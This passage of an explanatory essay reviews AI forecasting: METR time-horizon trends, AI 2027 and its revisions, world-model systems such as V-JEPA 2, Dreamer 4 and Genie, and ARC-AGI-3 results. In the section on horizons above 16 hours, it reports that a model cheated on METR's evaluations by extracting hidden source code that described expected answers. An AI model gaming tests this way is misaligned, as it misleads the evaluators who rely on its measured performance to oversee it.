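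The choice of doubling time matters more. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, from 2019 to early 2025. Using Time Horizon 1.1, METR found a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Part of this change comes from the new tasks, which lowered the estimate for GPT-4 by 35% and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%, making the trend between them steeper. Metavert puts METR's fit since 2023 at about 129 days after the correction.

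The same proportional increase in the time horizon may also be harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data on 26 AIs without assuming that a task's difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. Among tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

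Some of the rise after GPT-4 was therefore less impressive than it looked. But this doesn't explain the fast growth since early 2025, when the leading models' horizons were already longer than 30 minutes. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, the horizon grew more than fivefold in nine months, doubling every 3.7 months.

### Why values above 16 hours are unreliable

To find an AI's time horizon, the task length at which it fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the AI usually fails. Only five of its 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the length of the others. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR could not put a useful upper limit on the model's horizon. METR's David Rein warned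 that the result was very noisy, according to Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026).

Cheating makes the long tasks even harder to score. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which exploited flaws in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The Decoder reports that the model's time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating. METR considered none of these values reliable.

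METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in September with five separate tests, including a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, presents METR's newest measurements. These added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

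### From 12 hours to a working month

A working month is about 167 hours. Kwa and colleagues chose it as a target partly because new employees often start to be productive after about a month. Going from 12 hours to 167 is a 13.9-fold increase, or 3.8 doublings. Starting from Opus 4.6 in February 2026, that gives these dates:

| Doubling time | Basis | Growth per year | A 50% horizon of 167 hours |
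|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Models since 2024, before the correction | 17 times | January 2027 |
| 4 months | Kokotajlo's estimate, April 2026 | 8 times | May 2027 |
| 129 days | Models since 2023, after the correction | 7 times | June 2027 |
| 7 months | Approximate trend from 2019 to early 2025 | 3.3 times | April 2028 |

In March 2025 the central estimate from Kwa and colleagues was mid-2029, or 2027 if the faster recent trend continued. As in Cotra's model, the date depends less on the starting point than on the growth rate. If Opus 4.6's true horizon was only five hours, the date in the second row would move from May to October 2027. According to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, even a tenfold error in the starting point shifts the date by only about two years at the slower rate.

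The faster rate may not last. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, forecasts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. In *reinforcement learning*, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. AI companies had recently expanded this training from a small share of their computing power. Once it takes up a large share, the computing power used for it can't keep growing so much faster than the total.

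### What the horizon leaves out

According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, people who share METR's chart often imply that AI may soon replace many knowledge workers. METR says that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs. Its tasks are mostly self-contained software problems with automatic scoring, whereas most jobs involve working with other people, and it is often less clear what counts as success.

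Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether resources were limited or the environment changed by itself. For tasks of the same length, AI did worse on the messier ones, but it improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy tasks. If that holds for real work, messiness would delay automation but not prevent it. However, even the messiest tasks were scored automatically, so they were still less messy than most jobs.

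The people METR timed also lacked the background knowledge of someone who does the work every day. In a small test on METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, and the AIs' success rates fitted the contractors' times better than the staff's. By that measure, a 12-hour horizon corresponds to between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours of an experienced employee's work. If the horizon doubles every four months, reaching 12 hours of an experienced employee's work would take another 9 to 17 months.

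A 50% success rate is also too low for most uses. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was 3.1 hours in May 2026. Reaching one working month at the same success rate would take another 5.75 doublings, which would happen by spring 2028 if each doubling takes four months, or by September 2029 if each takes seven.

Even higher reliability is harder to predict. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) suggests that an AI's chance of failing is the same for each minute a task would take a human. An AI with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would then have a 99% horizon of about ten minutes. With the curve in the table of success rates above, it would be three or four minutes. METR can't yet tell which estimate is closer, because measuring a 99% horizon would need many more very short tasks.

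How much reliability an employer needs depends on how easy the work is to check. If a test can quickly identify a correct program, an AI that succeeds half the time can try again. If the attempts were independent, at least one of three would succeed 87.5% of the time. But GPT-5's results show that repeated attempts at the same task aren't independent, and for about a third of tasks near its horizon, trying again would never have helped.

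### How AI 2027 turned trends into dates

*AI 2027* used trends like these to forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive. Its first method estimated the time horizon such a coder would need and extended METR's trend to that point. Its second method estimated when AI would match people on a benchmark of machine-learning research problems, then added time for abilities the benchmark didn't test, such as working in large codebases with little feedback.

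AI 2027 uses a different calculation for the steps from full automation of coding to superintelligence. For each step, the forecast divides the estimated time human researchers would need without AI by the expected speed-up from AI. If a step would take people ten years and AI makes research 30 times faster, it takes four months. Each new milestone brings a larger speed-up, so this is a version of the feedback equation. In the scenario, coding is fully automated early in 2027 and superintelligence arrives around the end of the year.

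The scenario year was the authors' mode, and their medians were later, from 2028 to the early 2030s.

### titotal's critique

The shape of the forecast's time-horizon curve drew the most criticism. AI 2027 gave considerable weight to a faster-than-exponential curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal objected that this curve reaches an infinite horizon on a fixed date, almost regardless of how capable AI is at the start.

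If the first doubling takes four months, all later doublings together take another 36 months, so the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. The table below starts from 1.5 hours, the best 80% horizon in mid-April 2026. It also repeats one calculation with a starting horizon a thousand times shorter.

| Start | Target | Time if every doubling takes 4 months | Time if each doubling takes 10% less |
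|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 hours | 167 hours (a working month) | 27 months | 20 months |
| 1.5 hours | 2,000 hours (a working year) | 42 months | 27 months |
| 5.4 seconds | 2,000 hours | 81 months | 35 months |
| 1.5 hours | Infinite | Never | 40 months |

Starting from a task length a thousand times shorter adds about 40 months on the steady trend, but only about nine on the accelerating one. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the assumed acceleration, and titotal argued that the forecasters had little evidence for it. titotal also showed that a curve they published to illustrate the forecast did not come from their model.

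Lifland accepted some of these criticisms and revised the model, but he defended the idea of acceleration. He argued that people can carry out projects of almost any length, so an AI that matches them in every respect would have an unlimited horizon, which a steady exponential trend never reaches. He also thought that going from one-year to two-year projects probably requires fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day projects.

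This is a good reason to expect the curve to bend upwards eventually, but we can't use it to predict when. METR found that a steady exponential fitted the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a curve that reaches infinity. The shorter doubling times since 2024 could be the start of an acceleration, or a single change to a faster but steady rate.

The mistaken curve also skewed early comparisons between the forecast and reality, making GPT-5 seem like stronger evidence against the forecast than it was. In the thread *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a commenter noted that GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, while the published curve reached four hours by the end of 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, later found that the 80% horizon had grown at 66% of the pace of the published curve, but at 104% of the pace of a typical curve that the model actually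 produced.

### The revisions of December 2025 and April 2026

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model used time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. News reports said the group expected superintelligence in 2034, but its members' forecasts differed. Lifland expected the Automated Coder in 2032 and a takeoff of about two years, which roughly fits the reported date. Kokotajlo expected the Automated Coder in late 2029 and a takeoff of about one year, which gives superintelligence around the end of 2030.

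In April 2026 both moved their dates for the Automated Coder earlier. AI Futures Project gave four main reasons:

1. It switched to METR's Time Horizon 1.1, which has a steeper trend.
2. It added new results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.
3. Kokotajlo and Lifland shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months.
4. Kokotajlo lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

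These reasons overlap a good deal. The first three rely on METR's series, and the fourth relies on one forecaster's impression of a model whose horizon METR could not measure precisely. The group also pointed to evidence outside the benchmark, such as the annualized revenue of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which had exceeded $2.5 billion nine months after release.

Kokotajlo's new median was mid-2028. If the 80% horizon kept doubling every four months, it would not reach one working year until autumn 2029. His forecast therefore depended on the doublings getting faster, either because long tasks become easier to master or because AI accelerates research.

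### How AI 2027's predictions turned out

AI 2027 gave enough dated figures for its authors to check it against events. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated a pace for each quantitative prediction, with 100% meaning exactly on schedule. In February 2026 they put the overall pace for 2025 at about 65%. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave 75%, but they considered that a worse indicator.

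| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached it by October |
| AI's speed-up of software research | – | Behind schedule |

The speed-up fell behind mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. They judged most of the scenario's qualitative predictions to be on pace, including the prediction that coding agents would work more independently but often make mistakes. They graded their own work, but published the individual predictions and outcomes so that others could check them.

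The AI 2027 scenario covers 33 months, from April 2025 to the end of 2027. At 65% of that pace, the same events would take 51 months, and superintelligence would arrive in mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought slower growth in computing power and staff would delay it to mid-2030. By July 2026, a preliminary update put the pace at about 75%, which would mean superintelligence at the end of 2028, before accounting for slower growth in computing power and staff. In August they estimated the pace at 70–90%.

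These dates assume that one pace applies to the whole scenario. The predictions for 2025 mostly tested whether existing trends would continue, while the later part depends on AI speeding up its own development, so the accuracy of the 2025 predictions is weak evidence about the later ones.

### The uplift and revenue methods of August 2026

By August the group wanted methods that didn't depend on choosing the right time horizon. One uses AI companies' revenue. The other, which Lifland and colleagues prefer, uses *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at leading AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so they extrapolate the uplift minus one.

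Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The quantity to extrapolate then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. That gives May 2028. Changing one estimate at a time shows how much each matters:

| Change | Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Current uplift of 1.2 instead of 2 | May 2029 |
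| Uplift of 32 needed instead of 20 | September 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months instead of 5 | November 2027 |

The target is easier to justify than a required time horizon, because an Automated Coder is defined by how useful it is to a company. The current uplift and its doubling time are harder to measure. Kokotajlo based them partly on Anthropic's surveys of its own employees, who may overestimate how much AI helps them. If they consistently overestimate to the same degree, the estimate of the current uplift would be affected more than the estimate of its doubling time.

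All three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had chosen the inputs for each method. Lifland and colleagues also changed the model to account for the training needed before an AI can benefit from better software, which made very fast takeoffs less likely.

Their August forecasts for the Automated Coder combine the three methods with the other evidence, and assume that companies move as fast as is technically feasible:

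| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

They revised their forecasts again in November, after new measurements of how much AI was speeding up research. By August, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians had each moved about two years earlier since the start of the year. They disagreed much more about how long it could take if current trends fail, with their 90% dates four decades apart.

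## 2025 to 2026: systems built as world models and what they can do

Time horizons and coding uplift measure work on a computer, where an AI can try something, run a test and try again. A robot can't undo dropping a glass, so a model that predicts the results of actions would be especially useful for physical tasks. Since 2025 several groups have built systems for this purpose. Some choose actions, while others generate scenes that people or AI agents can explore.

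### V-JEPA 2: planning with a robot arm

V-JEPA 2 applies LeCun's idea of predicting representations instead of pixels to real robots. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained it at Meta in two stages:

1. An encoder with a billion parameters learned from more than a million hours of internet video. The researchers hid parts of each clip, and the network had to predict the representation of the missing parts.
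2. They froze the encoder and trained a smaller predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. Given the current image and a movement of the gripper, it learned to predict the representation of the next image. The clips had no labels for what the robot was trying to do or whether it succeeded.

The first stage is meant to teach how objects behave, so that the second only has to teach what the arm's commands do.

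To plan, the system needs a photograph of the desired result. It samples 800 possible movements, predicts a representation of each one's outcome, and measures how far that is from the photograph's representation. It then samples new movements near the best ones and repeats this ten times. Like the toy car, the system plans again after every movement, using a new camera image.

Assran and colleagues tested it on robot arms in two laboratories absent from its training data. They compared it with Octo, a model that maps images directly to movements and was trained on more than a million recorded robot movements.

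| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and put it elsewhere | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and put it elsewhere | 65% | 10% |

V-JEPA 2 succeeded more often at moving the box to a new place than at grasping it, even though moving it required grasping it first. The tasks used different goal photographs, and each success rate is a rough estimate from only 20 attempts, but V-JEPA 2's lead over Octo is clear.

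For the pick-and-place tasks, people also gave V-JEPA 2 photographs of two intermediate steps, one with the object in the gripper and one with it near its destination, and fixed the number of movements for each step. Without these subgoals, the system would have to plan much further ahead, and its errors would compound. In LeCun's 2022 design, the configurator would set such subgoals itself. The researchers also had to try several camera positions before they found one that worked, because the system has to infer from the image which way the arm will move.

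The V-JEPA 2 paper compares the model with Cosmos, NVIDIA's family of video generators for robots and self-driving cars, using the same kind of planning. The version of Cosmos tested had learned from 20 million hours of video and was trained further on the robot recordings. It took four minutes to choose each movement and never completed a pick-and-place task. In the same laboratory, V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds per movement and completed the task 80% of the time with the cup and 50% with the box.

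This supports LeCun's view that generating video wastes effort when the goal is to choose an action. But Meta ran the comparison itself, and Cosmos was slow, so it could consider only a tenth as many movements at each step. NVIDIA had mentioned planning only as a future use for Cosmos, so the result is little evidence of how well it does the job NVIDIA built it for.

### Dreamer 4: learning Minecraft from recordings

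Even 16 seconds is far too long for a video game that takes 20 actions a second. Dreamer 4 avoids the delay by practising inside its world model beforehand, so it can react at once during the game. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained it to find diamonds in Minecraft without letting it play the game. An experienced player has to make wooden, stone and iron tools before finding a diamond, which takes about 20 minutes and some 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions in all.

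DreamerV3 had needed up to 100 million steps of trial and error in the game to find its diamonds, as *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports. A half-trained robot can't safely practise like that in a kitchen, which is why Hafner and colleagues wanted a method that needs only recordings. They used 2,541 hours of people playing, with a record of every key press and mouse movement, and trained the agent in three phases:

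1. The world model learned to predict the next frame, in compressed form, from earlier frames and the player's actions.
2. The same network learned to imitate what the players did in 20 kinds of task, and to predict when a task had succeeded.
3. The agent practised inside the world model and learned from the predicted successes. A penalty kept its behaviour close to that of the human players.

The penalty probably matters a good deal. Earlier Dreamers played the real game during training, which revealed when they had exploited a flaw in the model. Dreamer 4 doesn't have that check during training, but if it stays close to what people do, it also stays close to situations in the model's training data.

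In 1,000 one-hour games, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe more than 90% of the time and an iron pickaxe 29% of the time. An agent based on Google's Gemma 3, a model trained on text and images, made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games. Dreamer 4 found diamonds in 0.7% of games, or about one in every 40 games in which it had an iron pickaxe. As with V-JEPA 2, researchers had divided the long task into a fixed list of subtasks for the system to carry out.

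The researchers tested the world model separately by having a person play inside it. The player could complete 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with five in the best earlier model, a version of Oasis. After the player had placed a few blocks, Oasis tended to add large structures that nobody had built. Dreamer 4 has a memory of only 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change. It can still attempt a 20-minute task, presumably because the screen shows most of what the agent needs.

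Hafner and colleagues also trained the model with key presses recorded for only 100 hours of the video. Its predictions still got 85% of the benefit of the full record by one measure of image quality, and all of it by another. When the recorded key presses came only from Minecraft's ordinary landscape, the model also learned most of what the keys do in two other parts of the game that look quite different. If this carries over to the physical world, robots could learn mostly from ordinary video, which is plentiful, and need only a small amount of expensive robot data. V-JEPA 2's use of only 62 hours of robot data also suggests this.

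### Genie and Marble: worlds to explore

*Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind model that turns a written description into a scene users can move through. The model runs at 720p and 24 frames per second. DeepMind says scenes stay largely consistent for several minutes and that the model can recall what a place looked like about a minute earlier. Users can also type in events, such as a change in the weather.

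The actions an agent can take by itself are much more limited. Hafner and colleagues left Genie 3 out of their comparison because it offered only camera movements and one general "interact" button. DeepMind had its SIMA agent pursue goals in the generated scenes by navigating through them. This shows that an agent can act in such scenes, but not that practice there improves its performance in the real world.

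DeepMind released Genie 4 in October 2026. It generates sound and speech, and users can add people or objects while the simulation runs. The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model* reports that its scenes stay consistent for up to two minutes, double the limit of Genie 3. 虎嗅网's *谷歌世界模型Genie 4似乎很强，但只能撑2分钟？* (2026), a Chinese technology site's article that cites The Verge, explains that the comparison is with the trial version of Genie 3. DeepMind had claimed "several minutes" for Genie 3, so the published figures don't show that Genie 4's scenes last longer than Genie 3's did in DeepMind's own tests in August 2025.

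The more interesting change in Genie 4 is that Gemini language models plan the order of events and check the frames, while the video model draws them. If a stove catches fire, for example, smoke should come next, and then perhaps the sprinklers. DeepMind calls this a step towards "hybrid world models". The design suggests that the video model alone was not good enough at cause and effect, and that a language model could make up for some of this. DeepMind acknowledges that objects can still change or disappear, especially in longer sessions and after several complicated edits.

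Marble, a product of computer scientist Fei-Fei Li's company World Labs, instead keeps its worlds consistent by building an explicit 3D scene, so a wall is still there when the camera turns back. Parker-Holder and Fruchter agree that this method gives consistent scenes, but say that worlds generated frame by frame are far more dynamic. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) presents the model that will run future versions of Marble. The model produces up to a minute of 1440p video with precise camera control.

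### What the well-funded ventures have published

Investors expect a lot from these systems. Inc. Russia reports that the Californian company Odyssey raised $310 million in June 2026 and that the chipmaker AMD planned to buy World Labs for $8.2 billion. The published results fall far short of those expectations, and most come from the companies themselves.

Odyssey uses small controllers to turn the predictions of its model, Odyssey-3, into commands. According to the company, a few dozen hours of demonstrations were enough to control several robot arms, which recovered from failed grasps although the training data contained no such failures. A controller trained on about two hours of *Grand Theft Auto V* also worked in *Red Dead Redemption 2* without further training. This transfer would be impressive, but the demos come without success rates, so they can't be compared with V-JEPA 2's results.

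The video company Runway describes Praxis-1, a model that learns from video before developers adapt it to their robots, in an essay the company sponsored (Germanidis, *Runway*). The Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi launched PAN 2 in November. PAN 2 receives a scene and a written action and predicts what happens next (WAM, *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events*, 2026). Like a JEPA, it predicts changes in an internal representation, but it then reconstructs the video so that people can compare the prediction with real events. Both organisations have released their models' weights, so outsiders can check the claims.

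LeCun left Meta to build world models at his own company, AMI Labs. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he repeated at a conference in July 2026 that large language models are a dead end. In September, Michael Rabbat, the company's head of world models, said AMI Labs was in a "research and building phase" and declined to discuss its product plans, according to *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (ClawBeat, 2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report. The V-JEPA 2 paper, which both men helped to write at Meta, is still a better guide to what LeCun's approach can do than the company's statements about its plans.

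### Do video models understand physics?

A model can show a ball rolling convincingly down a hill without having learned any physics, as TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible* points out. Researchers have therefore designed tests that measure whether a model's predictions are correct separately from whether its pictures look realistic.

In *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model* (2024), Kang and colleagues trained video generators on simulated shapes that moved and collided according to simple laws. The generators were accurate for speeds and sizes within the range of the training data but failed outside it, even with larger models and more data. They seemed to copy the most similar training example, matching it by colour before size, speed or shape. After training on red balls and blue squares, a generator shown a blue ball tended to turn it into a square.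 Vafa and colleagues' orbit network had a similar weakness.

*Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles?* (Motamed and colleagues, 2025) tested models on Physics-IQ, which uses film of real events. Each model received the beginning of a clip and generated a continuation, which was compared with what really happened. A score of 100 means that the model's video is as close to the real one as a second recording of the same event would be. The scale has no human baseline. None of the models scored above 30, and the ones with the most realistic pictures were not the most accurate.

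Scores have risen since then. On a newer version of the benchmark, Physics-IQ Verified, Odyssey-3 averaged 63.37 over four runs, according to Inc. Russia. Its developer also announced a score of 66.1, but that came from a single run in which it generated eight videos for each task and selected one, and the benchmark's rules require four runs. The change of version makes the comparison with the earlier score of 30 rough, but the gap is wide enough to suggest real progress. The new scores are still well below 100.

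IntPhys 2, which Bordes and colleagues at Meta released in 2025, tests whether a model can tell possible events from impossible ones, such as an object vanishing behind a screen. People were almost always right, while most models scored close to 50%, the score expected from guessing. The models tested date from mid-2025, so newer ones may do better. But the result is also a reason to be cautious about Physics-IQ scores, because a model can learn how familiar events usually continue without learning that solid objects don't vanish.

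### ARC-AGI-3: discovering the rules of a game

Language-based systems have meanwhile improved rapidly on a test that requires learning how an unfamiliar environment works. The ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026 with the paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Earlier ARC tests used static puzzles, but in this one an agent plays simple games on a coloured grid without being told the rules or the goal. It has to try actions, see what changes, work out what the objects do and guess what counts as winning. Later levels keep the earlier rules and add new ones.

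The scoring rewards agents that learn quickly. *VISTA* (2026) explains that an agent gets full credit for a level if it needs no more actions than a person playing for the first time, less credit if it needs more, and none if it doesn't finish. Later levels count for more. Counting actions matters because brute force can work when extra moves carry little penalty. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes the 2025 preview, in which the number of actions was only a tiebreaker and an agent could take up to 96,000 steps in one game.

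People can solve all the games. The ARC Prize Foundation has published these scores for AI models on games that it keeps largely out of public view:

| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's context management | 99.9% |

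The *harness* is the software that connects the model to the game. The standard harness is the same for every company, so its score of 62.7% is the one to compare with earlier models' scores. The other harness uses OpenAI's own methods for managing what the model keeps from earlier in the game. An agent loses points for wasted moves, so 62.7% isn't the share of games Astra solved.

### Is this world-modelling?

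There is a fairly strong case that these agents have world models. An agent can't match a person's number of moves by trying everything, so it has to predict what many of its actions will do. It also has to reuse those predictions when the layout changes and new rules appear. A memorized route would fail then, just as the taxi networks failed when they had to take a detour. The theorem of Richens and colleagues would also imply a world model, but nobody has shown that these agents meet its conditions.

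One reason for doubt is that companies may have trained their models on many similar games. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper warns that earlier ARC tests became vulnerable as training data began to target them. Keeping the test games private stops a model from memorizing them, but it doesn't stop a company from generating thousands of similar games to train on. If that happened, Astra could be very good at this type of game and much worse in other kinds of environments.

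Part of the rise may also come from better vision rather than better reasoning about rules. *DiG-bench* (2026) rewrote five of the public games, replacing the grid with short strings of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level of all five, though in March the same model had scored 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the rewritten games lost some of their spatial logic and did not measure efficiency against people. But they suggest that language-based systems could already discover rules of this kind when the scores were near zero, so this ability may have improved less since March than the scores imply.

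The difference between 62.7% and 99.9% can also be read in two ways. A sceptic could argue that Astra has no stable model of the game and that OpenAI's software compensates by preserving the right information. The other reading is that the notes serve as a model, as a hand-drawn map does for someone finding their way through a building. Whether the model is in the network or in its notes matters for LeCun's argument, which is about what the network learns, but not for what the whole system can do.

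On balance, the scores are good evidence against the broad claim that language-based systems can't learn how an unfamiliar environment works and plan in it, but weak evidence about the physical world. The games have exact rules that a person could write down in a few sentences, while nobody could write down everything a robot needs to know to fold a shirt. The leading models also learn from images, so their success doesn't show that text alone is enough. A more direct test would require the agent to predict the next screen before each move, and would score those predictions separately from its play.

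The table below shows how far each of the three kinds of world model had come by late 2026.

| Sense of "world model" | What works | For how long | What fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner representation | Language-based systems discover the rules of small, unfamiliar games; small networks track a board | Over several levels of a game | Small networks fail at detours and at applying what they learned to a related problem; evidence about physical environments is weak |
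| Planning simulator | A robot arm moves a cup to a new place in 80% of attempts; an agent trained only on recordings makes an iron pickaxe in 29% of Minecraft games | About 18 arm movements, with photographs of the intermediate steps; one-hour games, with a memory of 9.6 seconds | Grasping a box (25%), finding diamonds (0.7%), setting subgoals without human help |
| Scene generator | Realistic scenes with sound that respond to movement and typed instructions | Up to two minutes in Genie 4; "several minutes" claimed for Genie 3 | Objects drift or vanish, agents have few actions of their own, and physical predictions are often wrong |

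## From August 2025: the case for later dates and the results that followed

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and over the next few months many forecasters moved their dates for AGI later. Several researchers and writers were also arguing that language models lack something important, such as the ability to learn from experience, that larger training runs would not supply. More than a year of results now bears on their arguments.

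### Why GPT-5 disappointed forecasters

At the start of 2025 there was a reasonable case for expecting a leap in AI capabilities, because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning and training models much larger than GPT-4. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thought this might bring a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August. METR measured GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, as tdo noted in a forum thread, compared with 1 hour 50 minutes for the previous best model, xAI's Grok 4.

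Greenblatt estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer run. Progress was getting faster, but it had not jumped sharply enough to make AGI within a couple of years look likely. It was sensible to move to later dates, because the fast scenario had failed a fair test. In December the AI Futures Project also moved to later dates, but mostly because it had corrected its model.

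Going from GPT-5's time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes to eight hours would take 1.8 doublings, or about eight months at the pace of 2025. It took about six months, with Claude Opus 4.6 reaching roughly 12 hours in February 2026 on METR's newer set of tasks. Those tasks also raised GPT-5's figure to 3.6 hours, so part of the disappointment with GPT-5 was due to the test rather than the model.

Some forecasters soon had to revise their forecasts again. On 14 January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, made forecasts for 2026. A month later, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that her software engineering forecasts already looked much too conservative. Greenblatt wrote in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 had exceeded his expectations, and that Opus 4.6 had then exceeded them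 again.

### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) checks more systematically whether progress has sped up. It uses four measures:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- an index that combines several mathematics benchmarks
- an index based on WeirdML, in which a model writes code for unusual machine-learning problems

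Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity on a fixed date. A flexible curve can always match past data, so Epoch fitted each curve to only the early data, compared its predictions with the next six months of data, then added one data point and repeated the process.

On the first three measures, progress had clearly sped up. The best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for *reasoning models*, which write out a long chain of steps before answering, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, if one line is three times as steep as another that doubles every year, it doubles every four months.

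Two straight lines describe a single change from one steady rate to a faster one. Several curves that keep bending upwards predicted the data almost as well, so Epoch could not tell whether progress was still accelerating. It also couldn't isolate the cause, because companies began using more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer at about the same time. But the change dates from 2024, so the faster trend had been running for about a year when people took GPT-5 as a sign of a slowdown.

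WeirdML showed no acceleration. A model gets only five attempts and no outside tools, and companies have not focused their recent training on this kind of work. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. The other three measures consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so the sceptics could still be right about work that computers can't score.

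In spring 2026, Benjamin Todd asked in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* whether a second speed-up had begun with Claude Mythos Preview. On Anthropic's capabilities index, the model seemed to represent six months of progress in two. Todd estimated that its 80% time horizon should therefore be about six hours and called this a key result to watch. METR measured an early version at 3.1 hours, twice the previous best but about half of Todd's estimate.

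### Learning on the job

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made the best-known argument for later dates in June 2025. Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, reproduces his summary of it. In its strongest form it has five steps:

1. People are useful at work largely because they learn there, from their mistakes and from what their employer turns out to want.
2. A language model's parameters stay the same after training, so it starts every new session with the same skills.
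3. Written notes can carry facts from one session to the next, but they are a poor way to pass on a skill.
4. It is therefore hard to get humanlike work out of a model, however clever it is within one session.
5. Nobody has a reliable way to give models this ability, known as *continual learning*, so it will probably take years.

Patel compared step 3 to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving the next one written instructions. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) added that AI companies were paying suppliers to build practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. Patel argued that this would be a waste of money if the companies were close to an AI that learns as people do, since it could learn Excel at work.

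Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away, and named continual learning as one of the missing abilities. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, agreed with Patel that the lack of continual learning was a serious problem. Dario Amodei had said in August that there was some evidence to the contrary.

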